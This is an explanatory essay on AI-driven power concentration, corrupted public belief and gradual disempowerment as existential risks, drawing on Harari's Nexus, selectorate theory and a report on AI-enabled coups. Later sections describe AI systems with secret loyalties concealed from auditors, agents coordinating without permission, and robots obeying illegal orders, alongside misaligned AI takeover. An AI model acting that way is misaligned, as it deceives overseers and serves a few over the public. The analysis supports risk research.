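# Information networks and concentration of power as routes to existential risk from AI

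## How AI, information and power are linked to existential risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of what humanity could otherwise achieve. Artificial intelligence (AI) came to be discussed as such a risk mainly because people worried that machines smarter than humans might escape human control. Other arguments concern what people might do with AI, or allow to happen around it, even if it never escapes their control. A few people could use it to rule everyone else. The public could lose the ability to tell what is true. The elections, courts, newspapers and public offices through which a society finds and corrects its mistakes could decay.

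### Extinction and permanent loss

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced the concept of existential risk, counted both human extinction and the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential as existential catastrophes. Toby Ord's later wording, quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity*, is "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) uses a story to explain why a definition limited to extinction is too narrow. A totalitarian regime takes control of the earth and watches everyone so closely that nobody can rebel or escape. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture for decades and the last humans die. If only extinction counted, the eruption would be the catastrophe, although the worst of the damage came much earlier, when the regime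 secured control.

The word "permanent" also causes a problem if the world regime leaves a slight chance of escape. If humanity gets out after some centuries, the loss was not permanent, yet entry into such a regime is plainly the kind of event that people worried about existential risk want to prevent. Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore define an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys a large fraction of expected value, which is the sum of each possible future's worth multiplied by its probability. To use invented figures, suppose a free future, otherwise assured, is worth V, a future under the regime is worth close to nothing, and the chance of escape is 2 per cent. Entering the regime cuts expected value from V to about 0.02V, a loss of 98 per cent. If the rulers later block the last way out, they destroy what remained, and this counts as a second existential catastrophe under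 the definition. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) similarly reason that under a stable world tyranny that a revolution could just conceivably topple, humanity keeps its "potential" but loses most of its expected value.

Despite this gain in clarity, nobody can measure the chance of escape from a regime that does not exist, so two people who agree on every other fact about it may still disagree on whether it is existential. The meaning of "value" also depends on what one cares about. Someone who cares mostly about comfort will judge a rich but powerless humanity more favorably than someone who thinks self-government matters in itself.

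Most of the debate about AI, information and power concerns permanent loss rather than extinction, because people could survive all of the feared outcomes, including rule by a clique and a deluded or badly governed society. Extinction could still follow indirectly, for instance if a struggle for control made governments reckless with their weapons. Whether the feared outcomes count as existential risks therefore depends heavily on the definition. *Extinction of the human species*, a scholarly review, mentions "some more esoteric dystopian scenarios" but confines itself to risks that bear on extinction, a rule that would exclude nearly everything in this debate.

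*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but allows eventual recovery, and existential when humanity could never regain its full potential. It classes AI-enabled authoritarian control over hundreds of millions of people as catastrophic, and a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove as existential, though daily life might feel the same under both. An existential catastrophe can also unfold slowly. In a passage on climate change quoted in *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, Ord dates the catastrophe to the time when humanity destroys its potential, even if the final disaster comes long afterwards.

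### Networks, belief, power and lock-in

An information network consists of people, documents, institutions and machines linked by the exchange of information, and large groups use it to coordinate. Examples include a tax office with its registers and an electorate with its newspapers, parties and polling stations. In *Nexus* (2024), the historian Yuval Noah Harari traces such networks from the Stone Age to the age of AI. People now use AI both to produce the information that circulates in these networks and to interpret the information they receive.

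Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the intention behind it; disinformation is misinformation meant to deceive. The public can be mistaken or uninformed without either. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that people who know AI can argue skilfully for anything may stop listening to all arguments, including sound ones, and so ignore discoveries that should change their plans. A company that keeps its most capable system secret may leave the public unaware of what AI can do without telling any lies.

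Extreme power concentration means that a very small group makes the important decisions about humanity's future, with no effective check. The world is a long way from this. Walmart has the largest revenue of any company, equal to about 0.6 per cent of world output according to *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs (2026) divide the idea into three parts: AI lets an actor acquire power, the actor uses it to disempower most people, and the disempowerment becomes structurally entrenched. They define power as the ability to secure the outcomes one favours, even when others resist.

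That entrenchment is called lock-in, which means that a state of affairs, such as a regime or a set of values, becomes practically impossible to reverse. Stead and Hobbs include lock-in in their definition of extreme concentration, whereas 80,000 Hours treats it as a probable consequence. It seems better to separate lock-in from concentration, because permanence is the hardest thing to establish and including it in the definition makes it true by definition.

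### Three routes from serious to irreversible harm

Dean Ball, a member of the Strategic Futures team at the AI company OpenAI, observes in his personal essay *These Parchment Barriers* (2026) that political power has always depended on the cooperation of many people: soldiers and police who obey, officials who administer, and taxpayers who are willing to pay. AI could lead to concentrated control by removing this dependence. In this scenario, AI becomes able to do the work of those people, and a small group controls the best systems. The group uses them to seize the state or bypass it, for example in a coup that needs hardly any human accomplices. Everyone else loses their say, and the group finally closes off every way it might later lose power.

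Past tyrannies have ended because the ruler died, his generals deserted him, his subjects went on strike or rebelled, or a foreign rival outdid him. For a tyranny to cause irreversible harm, AI would have to block all of these routes at once. According to a profile by 80,000 Hours, automated economies and armies would weaken strikes and uprisings, AI systems could keep applying a dead ruler's values, and a regime that dominated the whole world would face no outside threat. In the same profile, 80,000 Hours concedes that seizing one institution, even the most powerful government, may be a long way from controlling all the important decisions. A successful coup in one country would therefore be a disaster, but not yet an existential one.

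AI can corrupt public belief by producing plausible text and images far faster than people can verify them. People, including officials, also come to rely on AI advisers whose slant they cannot detect. Some then believe false things, while others give up trying to find out what is true, a condition that Grey and Segerie call "epistemic learned helplessness". People no longer share a picture of the facts, so they cannot agree on which dangers are real or act together against them.

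On this route, serious harm would become irreversible only if people lost the means of checking claims and could not rebuild them, or if a deluded society made a decision that no later generation could undo. False beliefs can last for centuries and kill many people without ending humanity's prospects. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite the false tale that Jews murdered Christians for their blood, which persisted for centuries, and the belief in witches, which led to tens of thousands of executions in early modern Europe. For an error to become permanent, something would have to hold it in place, such as a regime that controlled every channel of information, or AI systems with fixed values on which everyone had come to depend. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect AI's effect on human reasoning to be positive overall. Taken alone, this route to an existential outcome is the weakest of the three.

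Collective decision-making can weaken without deception or conspiracy. Firms and public offices hand tasks to AI because it does them better or because their competitors have already done so, and each transfer makes sense by itself. Officials lose practice, workers lose bargaining power, and governments come to draw their revenue from data centres instead of wages. Parliaments still sit and citizens still vote, but their votes have less and less influence. Ball also argues that people can be on their way to disempowerment while voting continues. The fullest version of this argument is in work on gradual disempowerment, the step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state.

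The speed of change adds to the strain. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the past century's technical and political developments squeezed into ten years. The Cuban missile crisis would then have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to reply to the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision within twenty-four hours would probably have been different and much riskier. Bad decisions made under pressure can still be corrected as long as somebody has the power to correct them. The harm would become irreversible once people could no longer take back what they had handed over to AI systems, because society could not run without those systems and because human labour, military service and consent had lost the value that once gave those in power a reason not to ignore them.

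### How these routes differ from AI takeover

In an AI takeover, the machines themselves end up in charge. Developers train a system whose goals differ from theirs, and it becomes capable enough to outwit them and disempowers humanity to pursue its own goals. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, puts the chance of takeover at roughly 50% if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can.

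When AI creates existential risk through control, belief or institutions, by contrast, it may be doing exactly what its operators want. Grey and Segerie separate misalignment, where the system pursues the wrong goals, from misuse, where it "may function exactly as designed" and a person intends the harm. They add systemic risks, which arise from the way AI fits into society and which no single actor intended. Concentrated control is mostly misuse, weakened decision-making is mostly systemic, and corrupted belief can be either. In September 2026 posts reproduced in The Western Journal's *Sam Altman Warns a Super-AI Is on the Way*, Altman, the head of OpenAI, similarly distinguished the danger of losing control of the future to AI from the danger of too much concentration of power.

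Measures that reduce the risk of an AI takeover can increase the risk that people use AI to seize power. If engineers learned to make AI perfectly obedient, they would prevent an AI takeover but also give a would-be dictator the reliable subordinates he lacked. 80,000 Hours notes that, conversely, people who want power may hesitate to use AI to seize it while they fear that the AI might turn on them. Having only one developer might lower the risk of an AI takeover, because a developer with no competitors would have less reason to cut corners on safety, but it might also raise the risk of domination by whoever ran that developer. The 80,000 Hours profile reaches no conclusion about how these effects balance out, but it points to measures that reduce both risks, such as audits that search AI systems for hidden objectives.

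The boundary is sometimes blurry. A society that gradually hands over its functions to AI may end up controlled by a few owners or by systems that nobody controls, and 80,000 Hours expects many scenarios to involve some of both.

### How the routes feed one another

80,000 Hours divides the causes of extreme power concentration into power grabs, economic forces and epistemic interference. In a power grab, actors use AI to help them seize existing institutions. Economic forces could make some actors so rich that they influence those institutions easily or bypass them. Epistemic interference, intended or not, erodes people's ability to understand events and coordinate in their own interest. 80,000 Hours lists secrecy, the speed of change, biased AI advisers and persuasion campaigns among its sources.

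About half of world output, roughly 50 trillion dollars a year, pays for human labour. If AI did most of that work, a similar share might go to the owners of the AI. Governments that now depend on taxes from healthy, productive workers would depend on a few companies instead, and would lose a selfish reason to look after everyone else. Replacing human labour with AI could therefore both concentrate control and weaken decision-making.

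Each process can then speed up the others. Whoever seizes a government or a leading company finds it easier to amass wealth and to control what people learn. Wealth buys political influence and makes it easier to seize power. A public that cannot see what is going on will resist neither the concentration of wealth nor the seizure of power. 80,000 Hours illustrates this with an invented story in which AI companies supply most of the US government's tax revenue. The president proposes to block a merger that would give one company 60 per cent of the country's AI computing power. Economic models run on one of the merging firms' systems predict collapse and Chinese dominance if the merger is blocked. Citizens consult their personal AI advisers, most of them built by the same two firms, and are told that the merger serves the national interest. The proposal fails without any use of force.

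A scenario like this shows only that the steps fit together. But because one step makes the next more likely, a sceptic who multiplies many modest probabilities as if the steps were independent will underestimate the risk. The same dependence can also reduce the risk, since a free press or a strong rival company that breaks one link weakens the others. 80,000 Hours lists several such obstacles: AI may hit a ceiling, competition may spread good systems widely, and people who hold power today will fight to keep it. The experts it consulted disagree about which of the three processes matters most. It describes epistemic interference as the least studied and doubts that such interference could produce extreme concentration of power on its own.

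### Kinds of evidence

No society has yet gone through an existential catastrophe, so researchers have to argue from partial evidence. They can use theory to work out which conditions would make a regime permanent, but not whether those conditions will ever hold. Historians can trace how earlier information technologies spread falsehood and how dictatorships rose and fell, but all those dictatorships needed human soldiers and officials, and AI might change that. Experimenters can isolate how a conversation with a chatbot affects the beliefs of a few thousand volunteers over days or months, but must guess at the effect on a country over decades. Researchers who observe elections and surveillance can study AI in use at full scale, but they struggle to separate its influence from everything else and can study only the systems that exist so far. Case records, such as ownership figures, contracts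 and incident reports, can prove that somebody holds a certain power or that a certain failure is possible, but not how often it will lead to anything worse. Expert judgement is the only source that directly addresses the probability of the final outcome, and nobody can check such forecasts against a record of past cases. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* accepts that software "need not be autonomous" to do terrible damage, but urges readers to examine the assumptions behind seemingly precise estimates of catastrophe. Evidence is therefore most plentiful for the early steps of each chain, such as persuasion, surveillance and the ownership of computing power, and scarcest for the step at which a society loses the power to recover.

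## Theory: Harari's account of information networks

Harari's *Nexus* offers one explanation for all three routes. He argues that humans grew powerful by forming large networks, that these networks have often spread error as efficiently as knowledge, and that AI is now joining them as a member that can act on its own. The blurb in Penguin Random House's *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari* calls AI an information network that "threatens to annihilate us". The book develops its argument more gradually, and much of it concerns how societies notice their mistakes.

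### Truth, order and scale

Harari argues that information sometimes represents reality and sometimes does not, "but it always connects". For example, a national anthem does not describe anything, and a horoscope is a poor guide to the future, but each can get thousands of people to act together. He therefore asks what network a piece of information creates, as well as whether it is true. He rejects what he calls the naive view of information, that having more of it brings people closer to the truth, which then makes them wiser and more powerful.

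Connection matters because it lets people cooperate in large numbers. Members of a small band can cooperate because they know one another, but a kingdom of a million people cannot work that way. Shared stories made larger groups possible, because strangers who wanted to cooperate "just had to know the same story", according to a line reproduced in Goodreads' *Nexus Quotes*. Gods, nations and money all depend on such stories, since they exist only as long as enough people believe in them. In the IMF's *Yuval Noah Harari on Human Evolution and the AI Revolution* (2024), Harari said that trust built on such stories is also the foundation of economies.

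Myth and bureaucracy together made large societies possible. A story can inspire people to pay for an army, but recording who has paid requires documents, and officials to file and retrieve them. In a 2026 interview with Czech Television, quoted at length in Antena 3's *„Oamenii sunt vacile viitorului”, spune Yuval Harari*, Harari said that an individual human is not much stronger or cleverer than other animals, and that human power comes from banks, courts, religions and states, which let millions of people cooperate.

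A network of this kind must find out enough truth to grow food, cure diseases and win wars, and keep enough order for people to follow common rules. These aims conflict, because an honest inquiry into a dynasty's origins or a scripture's accuracy may add to knowledge but weaken obedience. In reading notes on the book, Wink (2025) quotes Harari as saying that the history of information networks has always involved "a balance between truth and order", and that sacrificing either does harm. The best-informed network does not necessarily win, because one that is badly wrong about the world may still be strong if its members stay united.

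### Self-correcting mechanisms

Every network makes mistakes, so Harari judges networks largely by whether they can find and correct their own errors. Kirkus Reviews highlights his contrast between the US Constitution, which includes a procedure for amending it, and holy books that believers consider infallible. The Catholic Church has revised its doctrine over the centuries without admitting error. As the reading notes *nexus book* explain, it blamed individuals for misreading God's word and never the institution itself. Scientific institutions, by contrast, publish their own errors and, as Wink notes, give Nobel prizes to people who overturn accepted views.

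Self-correction requires more than free speech. Harari writes that "in a completely free information fight, truth tends to lose", because research takes time and money while a pleasing fiction takes little of either. Somebody has to fund the courts, laboratories and newsrooms that give truth an advantage. These institutions also produce quarrels, and a society that questions everything may fall into disorder. A government has to correct itself while keeping order, but science mostly avoids this difficulty because, as Wink puts it, journals do not police streets or command armies.

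Harari describes democracies as decentralised networks in which the legislature, executive, courts, press and universities are separate nodes that keep one another in check. Elections are only part of this arrangement. He does not call a majority's rule democratic if that majority jails its critics or cancels the next vote, because it has then destroyed the means by which it might learn that it was wrong. A totalitarian regime sends information to a single centre and tolerates no independent body that could contradict the centre. Philosophy Now's *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari* summarises the result as a centre that receives more information than it can handle, makes damaging mistakes and has no mechanism for correcting them.

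Technology does not determine whether a society becomes democratic or totalitarian. In Big Think's *How to safeguard your mind in the age of junk information*, Harari says that ancient kings and emperors lacked the information to manage every subject's life. He says the telegraph, radio and television then made both mass democracy and totalitarianism possible. Even the Soviet Union had too few agents to follow everyone and too few analysts to read their reports, and human watchers get tired, so its people kept some privacy.

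### A member that decides and creates

Harari distinguishes tools from agents. HotNews.ro's *Yuval Noah Harari* collects two examples of tools from several of his interviews: a printing press does not write books or choose which ones to print, and an atom bomb does not pick its target. Earlier media changed the world, but a person made the decision at each step. AI can make decisions and produce new ideas, so for the first time some members of the network are not human.

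Harari gave concrete examples in an interview with the Spanish newspaper El País, published in Czech by Britské listy as *Yuval Noah Harari* (2026). He said that an AI weapon on a drone can decide which building to hit, while a knife cannot decide whether to cut salad or a person. When Google's program AlphaGo beat a world champion at the board game Go in 2016, it won with a style of play that no human had used. Harari asks what would happen if thousands of such systems were as inventive in finance and moved huge sums among themselves, from computer to computer with no person in between. The evaluation organisation METR reported in August 2026 that AI agents under test had coordinated with one another without permission that July, which is early evidence on how networks with non-human members may behave.

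AI's ability to use language makes the change more serious, given the role of stories in the theory. If laws, scriptures, contracts and money consist of words, a machine that handles words better than people do has access to everything that holds a society together. Harari told an audience in London in October 2026 that "everything made of words will be taken over by AI", according to The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026).

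AI may also weaken an information network's ability to correct itself. HotNews.ro retells Harari's example of a bank customer who is refused a loan and asks why, but nobody at the bank can explain the algorithm's decision. Without a reason, the customer has nothing specific to contest, and the bank cannot tell whether the refusal was a mistake. Philosophy Now argues that an AI which displaced all other sources of information would correct nothing, even though machine learning systems improve with data, because it could not detect what it was missing. Harari compares such an AI to a holy book believed to be infallible. Believers always needed human interpreters for scripture, and those interpreters could disagree, but an AI that people trusted in the same way could interpret itself.

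### The public conversation and the dictator's adviser

Harari treats democracy as a conversation in which citizens must be able to argue about what to do and trust institutions enough to accept the outcome when they lose. Bots posing as people damage both the debate and the trust. People who argue with a bot cannot persuade it, and everything they reveal while trying helps it persuade them. Antena 3's *Autorul „Sapiens” crede că AI va primi controlul sistemului financiar mondial* reports a 2026 interview with The Economist in which Harari said that AI makes it possible to mass-produce intimacy, so one system could act as friend, confidant or romantic partner to millions of people and use what it learned to influence their votes and purchases. If the democratic conversation then breaks down, frightened voters may welcome a strongman who promises to restore order.

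AI offers dictators the constant surveillance that the Soviet Union lacked, but Harari thinks it also puts them at risk of losing control, a danger that democracies share to a lesser degree. Suppose a ruler receives more reports than he can read and asks an AI system to sort them. The system begins by summarising the reports, then it drafts the options, and eventually the ruler only chooses from its list, so whoever or whatever writes the list governs. *Nexus* compares this with the Roman emperor Tiberius, whose guard commander Sejanus gained power by controlling what information reached him. In a centralised network, a system would only have to control one man's information, whereas in a democracy it would have to mislead parliament, judges, newspapers and opposition parties at once.

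The ruler also has few ways to discover that the adviser is wrong, because he has silenced the people who might have told him. A chatbot trained on honest data may even start criticizing the regime, which cannot deter it with the threat of prison.

These dangers can deter autocrats only while AI remains partly unreliable or opaque. Harari's warning therefore gives them as much reason to demand better control over AI as to hold back.

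### Remedies

Harari's proposals mostly aim to keep it possible to correct errors. He would ban bots that pretend to be human and require platforms to disclose how their algorithms select what to spread. He wants developers to build systems that allow for their own fallibility, and he wants public bodies with enough expertise to respond to problems legislators did not foresee. *Nexus* adds principles for personal data. Those who collect data should use it for the good of the person it describes, as a doctor does, and no single body should hold all of it. If governments and companies increase their surveillance of citizens, citizens should be able to monitor them more closely too. No system should permanently categorise people by their past behaviour.

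The ban on false humans has wide appeal, but platforms must know who is human to enforce it, and the simplest way to find out is to make everyone prove their identity. A carelessly designed ban would create part of the surveillance system that Harari fears.

Harari does not ask for a halt to AI. He told The Nerve's audience that existing systems can do much good in medicine and transport, but that the race to superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses the best human experts in nearly all intellectual work, should be avoided. A World Economic Forum session in January 2026 considered whether societies should grant AI systems legal personhood, and Winey reposts a summary and transcript of it in *Yuval Noah Harari*. The question matters to Harari's theory because a legal person can typically own property, sign contracts and go to court. In the El País interview, he conceded that the law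 does not yet let AI run finance on its own account. Lawmakers can keep that barrier in place without solving any technical problem.

### The cows and the bond market

In a series of interviews in 2026, Harari shifted his emphasis from falsehood to incomprehension. Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of The Economist, conducted the interview that newspapers quoted most, as Mint's *Harari's warning* records. According to Hindustan Times' *Yuval Noah Harari on the economic and political perils of AI*, he called trust "the most important asset in the world" and described money as an imaginative way to build it between strangers. He argued that trust is moving from people to machines, citing people who trust the bitcoin algorithm more than bankers and others who distrust journalists but accept whatever an algorithm puts in their feed.

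beppegrillo.it's *Harari* gives a longer account, in Italian, of how he thinks finance would change hands. People delegate more financial decisions to AI because it handles the data better. The systems invent instruments far more complicated than shares and bonds, which people can no longer follow. A crisis comes, and a government learns that the AI recommends a certain step. Nobody knows why, but ministers feel they have to believe it. "The human financial system controls the lives of cows and chickens", he told The Economist, though the animals have no idea that finance exists, and he added that humans would probably be in that position in ten years. He described something similar in war, where people still pull the trigger while AI increasingly selects the targets.

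Press reports attribute this comparison to several occasions. The fullest English version comes from the podcast The Rest Is Politics, as quoted in Plant Based News' *Artificial Intelligence*. Harari imagines telling a cow that it will die because movements in bond prices and the dollar have bankrupted the company that owns it. "In 10 years, we could be the cows", he said, even if the AIs were not evil and did not try to destroy anyone. The slogan "we are the cows of the future" comes from the Czech Television programme Hyde Park Civilizace.

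Harari returned to the theme in a conversation with Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division. They recorded it in London in August, and it was published on a Microsoft website on 18 November as The Humanist Review's *On the Eve of Abundance* (2026). A Romanian news report, *Distrugerea omenirii de către AI va veni fără a ucide o singură*, puts the cow slogan in its headline, but its text presents the slogan as something Harari had said before. From the conversation itself, the report quotes his remark that humans could destroy themselves mentally through AI, whereas nuclear weapons destroy physically. It also paraphrases his main fear, that within five, ten or twenty years AI could build systems of finance, government and science that humanity collectively cannot understand, even though cities would still function and businesses might prosper.

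Harari's forecasts are less firm than the headlines suggest. Hindustan Times reports that he considers AI control of finance "almost inevitable". Antena 3 quotes him as saying that AIs will take control within ten years, then immediately adding that this is not inevitable. According to beppegrillo.it, he accuses industry leaders of using the word "inevitable" to escape responsibility. When the journalist Maria Ressa asked him in October how much time remained to act, he answered, "Nobody has any idea." The ten-year forecast seems best read as a guess about what will happen if nobody changes course.

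### Two earlier theorists

The Canadian economic historian Harold Innis had already linked media to forms of rule in *Empire and Communications* (1950). Stone, clay and parchment last for centuries but are hard to transport. He thought they favoured priests and tradition, while papyrus and paper, which are easier to transport, favoured administrators who governed over long distances. In his view, large empires endured when they balanced the two kinds of media. Innis also held that whoever controls the dominant medium gains a monopoly of knowledge, until people at the margins adopt a new medium and break it.

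Like Innis, Harari believes that communication determines the scale of political power, but he pays less attention to the physical medium and who owns it. Applied to AI, Innis's approach would focus on chips, data centres and the price of running a model. Innis's history also gives a reason to doubt that any monopoly of knowledge lasts forever, although past monopolies never controlled a medium that could itself search for challengers.

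Friedrich Hayek's essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) anticipates Harari's point about the overloaded centre. Hayek argued that the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among people who know their own circumstances, such as a half-empty ship or an idle machine, and that much of it would be out of date before a planner could collect it. Prices let people use this knowledge without anyone gathering it. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers everywhere use less of it without knowing whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for the metal.

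Harari expects machines to understand the whole world economy in far more detail than any human could. If he is right, AI weakens one of the classic explanations for why central planning fails. A follower of Hayek can answer that people often discover what they want or can do only by choosing and trying, so some of the knowledge a planner would need does not exist until they act.

Hayek's tin example also creates a difficulty for the comparison with cows. Nobody in it needs to understand why tin is scarce, and the system works partly for that reason. Most people who have a mortgage today could not explain the bond market. If failing to understand the system were enough to put people in the position of cows, most of humanity would have been in it for a century or more. Unlike a cow, a mortgage holder can change banks, sue, join a union or vote for a government that regulates lenders. These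 powers depend on somebody understanding the system well enough to act on his behalf, and Harari's argument is strongest where no such person is left.

### Objections from reviewers

Killian Fox, reviewing *Nexus* for The Guardian in 2024, praised its critique of machine learning but found "curious blind spots", including how little it discusses capitalism. Describing networks can make companies' decisions about what would earn money look like the behaviour of a system. The book does describe technology firms that lobby against regulation and blame users for harms their own algorithms caused, and it warns that rich countries may extract data from poor ones as they once extracted cotton and rubber. Harari's 2026 interviews with the journalist Nicola Abé focus more on the companies. In Mladina's *Ko se ločita kapitalizem in človeštvo* (2026), he explains why people should fear American technology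 firms more than killer robots, and the headline of *A las grandes tecnológicas la compasión, la empatía o la democracia les* (Abe, 2026) says that big technology firms find compassion, empathy and democracy irrelevant. The objection still partly stands, because his remedies mostly regulate what the owners of AI may do and say little about whether so few people should own it.

*Reflections on Chapter 6 of Harari's Nexus*, a post on the blog Philosophics, agrees that self-correction is better than the alternative but argues that Harari overrates how fast and how well it works, and that he assumes there is an accessible truth for institutions to converge on. The objection about speed is serious for AI risk, because courts and journals that take years to correct an error may be useless against systems that change every few months. The objection about truth is weaker, because people can know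 that a harvest failed or that a bank refused the wrong customer without settling what truth ultimately is.

*Nexus* covers history from the Stone Age to chatbots, so it has to be selective, and it relies heavily on spectacular failures such as the witch hunts, Stalinism and the violence in Myanmar. One good counterexample is enough to refute the idea that more information always leads to truth. But Harari also claims that truth "tends to lose", and to show that this is the usual outcome, he would need to count the cases in which truth won.

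Harari's predictions are hardest to defend against the charge of speculation when he gives dates, because nobody can predict from the history of printing or radio what finance will look like in 2036. His better reply is that a warning need only describe a danger plausible enough to justify precautions. This defends his policy advice, but the scenario is still not evidence that the danger is likely.

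### Definitions, testable claims and the step to ruin

Some of Harari's theory is true by definition. The definitions may be useful, but they don't predict anything. Harari uses "information" for whatever connects people into a network, so no discovery could show that information fails to connect people. Similarly, if "democracy" means a system with strong self-correcting mechanisms, then all democracies can correct themselves, because a country that stops doing so no longer counts as a democracy.

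Other claims could turn out to be false. Countries with independent courts and a free press might prove no better at correcting large mistakes than one-party states. Accurate reports might usually beat false ones in open competition. Rulers might find ways to check their AI advisers, for instance by having rival systems audit each other. The claim that AI is an agent depends partly on the definition. In a thin sense, even a thermostat is an agent, because it makes decisions. In a richer sense, an agent has aims of its own, whereas today's systems mostly work on tasks that people set. Harari's argument does not need the richer sense, provided operators cannot foresee or check what their systems will do.

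At The Nerve's event, Harari made the bolder claim that there is no example of a less intelligent entity controlling a more intelligent one, noting that chickens do not control humans. There are exceptions among humans, since voters dismiss governments full of people cleverer than they are, and generals obey ministers who could not plan a battle. Harari could reply that the differences in intelligence between humans are tiny compared with the gap he expects between humans and AI. The claim also fits badly with his own theory, in which humans came to dominate other animals through institutions and owed little to individual cleverness. By that reasoning, a brilliant machine with no bank account, no legal standing and no one who obeys it would have little power until people gave it a place in their institutions.

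Whether AI ruins humanity therefore depends less on how intelligent it becomes than on what powers people hand over and whether they can take them back. The comparison with cows leaves this out. Bond prices can lead to a cow's death only because the people who trade the bonds want beef and the cow has no say. A society that had merely stopped understanding its banks could still decide to close them. Humans would be in the cow's position only if they also lost their say and something led to the system being used against them or to their being neglected. The cause might be the AI's owners, AI systems with their own aims, or competition that prevents firms and states from stopping. *Nexus* contains some material on each of these, but it does not show that any of them would last.

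## Theory: how AI could let a few people rule without wide cooperation

Subjects have often been able to take power back from a ruler because the soldiers, officials and workers he depended on could refuse to cooperate. In 1973 the two most senior officials of the US Justice Department left office rather than carry out President Nixon's order to dismiss the prosecutor who was investigating him. The next official in line carried out the order. Refusal stops a ruler only if he cannot find someone else to carry out his orders, and AI could give him as many substitutes as he can afford.

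### Why rulers share

Selectorate theory uses this dependence to predict how governments spend money. Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and Siverson, who developed it with Alastair Smith, assume that leaders want above all to stay in office. The selectorate is everyone with some say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the supporters the leader needs to stay in power. In a democracy, the selectorate is the adult citizens, and the coalition is as many voters as it takes to win. In a one-party state, the selectorate may be the party's members and the coalition its central committee. A junta may depend on a few generals and colonels.

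A leader can reward his supporters with public goods, such as clean water, which benefit everybody, or with private goods, such as cash and contracts, which go only to them. Rivals are always trying to win over the same supporters, so, according to the talk in Harvard Growth Lab's *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability*, the leader has to give them just enough that they would not do better by defecting.

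An invented example shows what happens when the coalition shrinks. A country of one million people has 100 million dollars to spend and could fund four public projects at 25 million dollars each. Clean water would be worth 1,000 dollars to every citizen, roads 250, schools 100 and parks 50, so each project is worth more to the country than it costs. In this example, a rival's competing offer forces the leader to choose whatever his supporters prefer and keep nothing for himself. For each project, he therefore compares its value to one supporter with the share that supporter would get if the 25 million dollars were split among the coalition instead.

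| Supporters the leader needs | Projects he funds | Public spending | Cash per supporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600,000 | water, roads, schools, parks | $100 million | $0 |
| 300,000 | water, roads, schools | $75 million | $83 |
| 150,000 | water, roads | $50 million | $333 |
| 50,000 | water | $25 million | $1,500 |
| 1,000 | none | $0 | $100,000 |

The leader's character is the same in every row. With 1,000 supporters, he can give each of them $25,000 for the price of the water system, so they prefer the money.

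The size of the selectorate also matters. *Policy failure and political survival* (2020) explains that supporters who could easily be left out of the next coalition stay loyal for smaller rewards, and that the leader can make less effort on their behalf. The theory concerns human supporters, but it extends naturally to machines. An officer who knows that a robot could do his job is like a party member whom many others are eager to replace, so his bargaining power would fall even before anyone automated his job. If AI eventually replaced the whole coalition, the leader could keep the 100 million.

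Political scientists have criticised some of the statistical tests behind the theory. Its proponents conceded a point about method but stood by their claim that coalition size predicts public spending. Even if the proponents are right, the theory gives no reason to think that a ruler who needs nobody will be cruel. He might build the water system because he wants to, but his subjects would have no way to make him.

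### Three ways to do without accomplices

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider how a small group might illegitimately seize state power by relying on AI instead of the human supporters earlier plotters needed, if AI outperformed the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking. They think the most likely plotters are leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials. They find it most plausible that such plotters would at first seek much more modest power. Possible motives include personal glory, an ideology, and the belief that a global catastrophe or extreme misuse of AI would follow if they did not take control.

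One risk factor is singular loyalty, in which AI systems openly obey one person or a small group. This can happen without anyone plotting it. In one of the report's hypothetical scenarios, an army facing a hostile power hurries to replace soldiers with robots. Developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority when they conflict, so the robots carry out some illegal orders. In another scenario, an AI company lets its automated engineers follow any lawful instruction because managers think further ethical limits would hurt productivity.

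Leaders have legitimate authority, so it is hard to say exactly when a machine should disobey them. A president and a supreme court may each claim that the law is on their side. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an interview with Filan, Davidson said that current law might allow the US military to program robots simply to follow the president's instructions.

Secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, built into an AI system, to serve one person or group while appearing to serve its official purpose. A whole workforce of copies can share the same loyalty. Researchers have already trained models to conceal their aims, but Davidson and colleagues describe this deception as basic and easy to discover. In 2025 it would have been very difficult to give a prominent model a secret loyalty without other staff noticing. Davidson and colleagues expect this to become easier as AI takes over the work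 of AI development and fewer people monitor it. Detection methods should improve as well, so whether a secret loyalty is discovered depends largely on whether outside auditors have tools as good as the company's and enough access to use them.

Exclusive access means a few people control far better AI than anybody else has. The cost of developing a frontier system was rising about 2.5-fold a year when the report appeared, which could drive out smaller competitors, and a government might merge the remaining projects for security reasons. Access could also narrow inside a company, because researchers need powerful models for their work, but once AI does that work, perhaps only the executives will still use them.

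Developers already have new AI systems before the public does. Anthropic, for example, developed Claude 3.5 Sonnet between January and March 2024 and released it in June. Such a delay would matter far more if progress accelerated. Davidson gives a 40% chance that fully automated AI research would produce three years' worth of progress in its first four months.

Each of these conditions makes the others more likely. A chief executive whose automated staff obeys only him has no colleagues to report him for building a secret loyalty into the next system. A president with exclusive access to excellent advice could learn how to get obedient systems into the army and whether those systems would support him in a coup, whereas past plotters had to guess whom they could trust, and a wrong guess could be fatal.

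### The arithmetic for 2030

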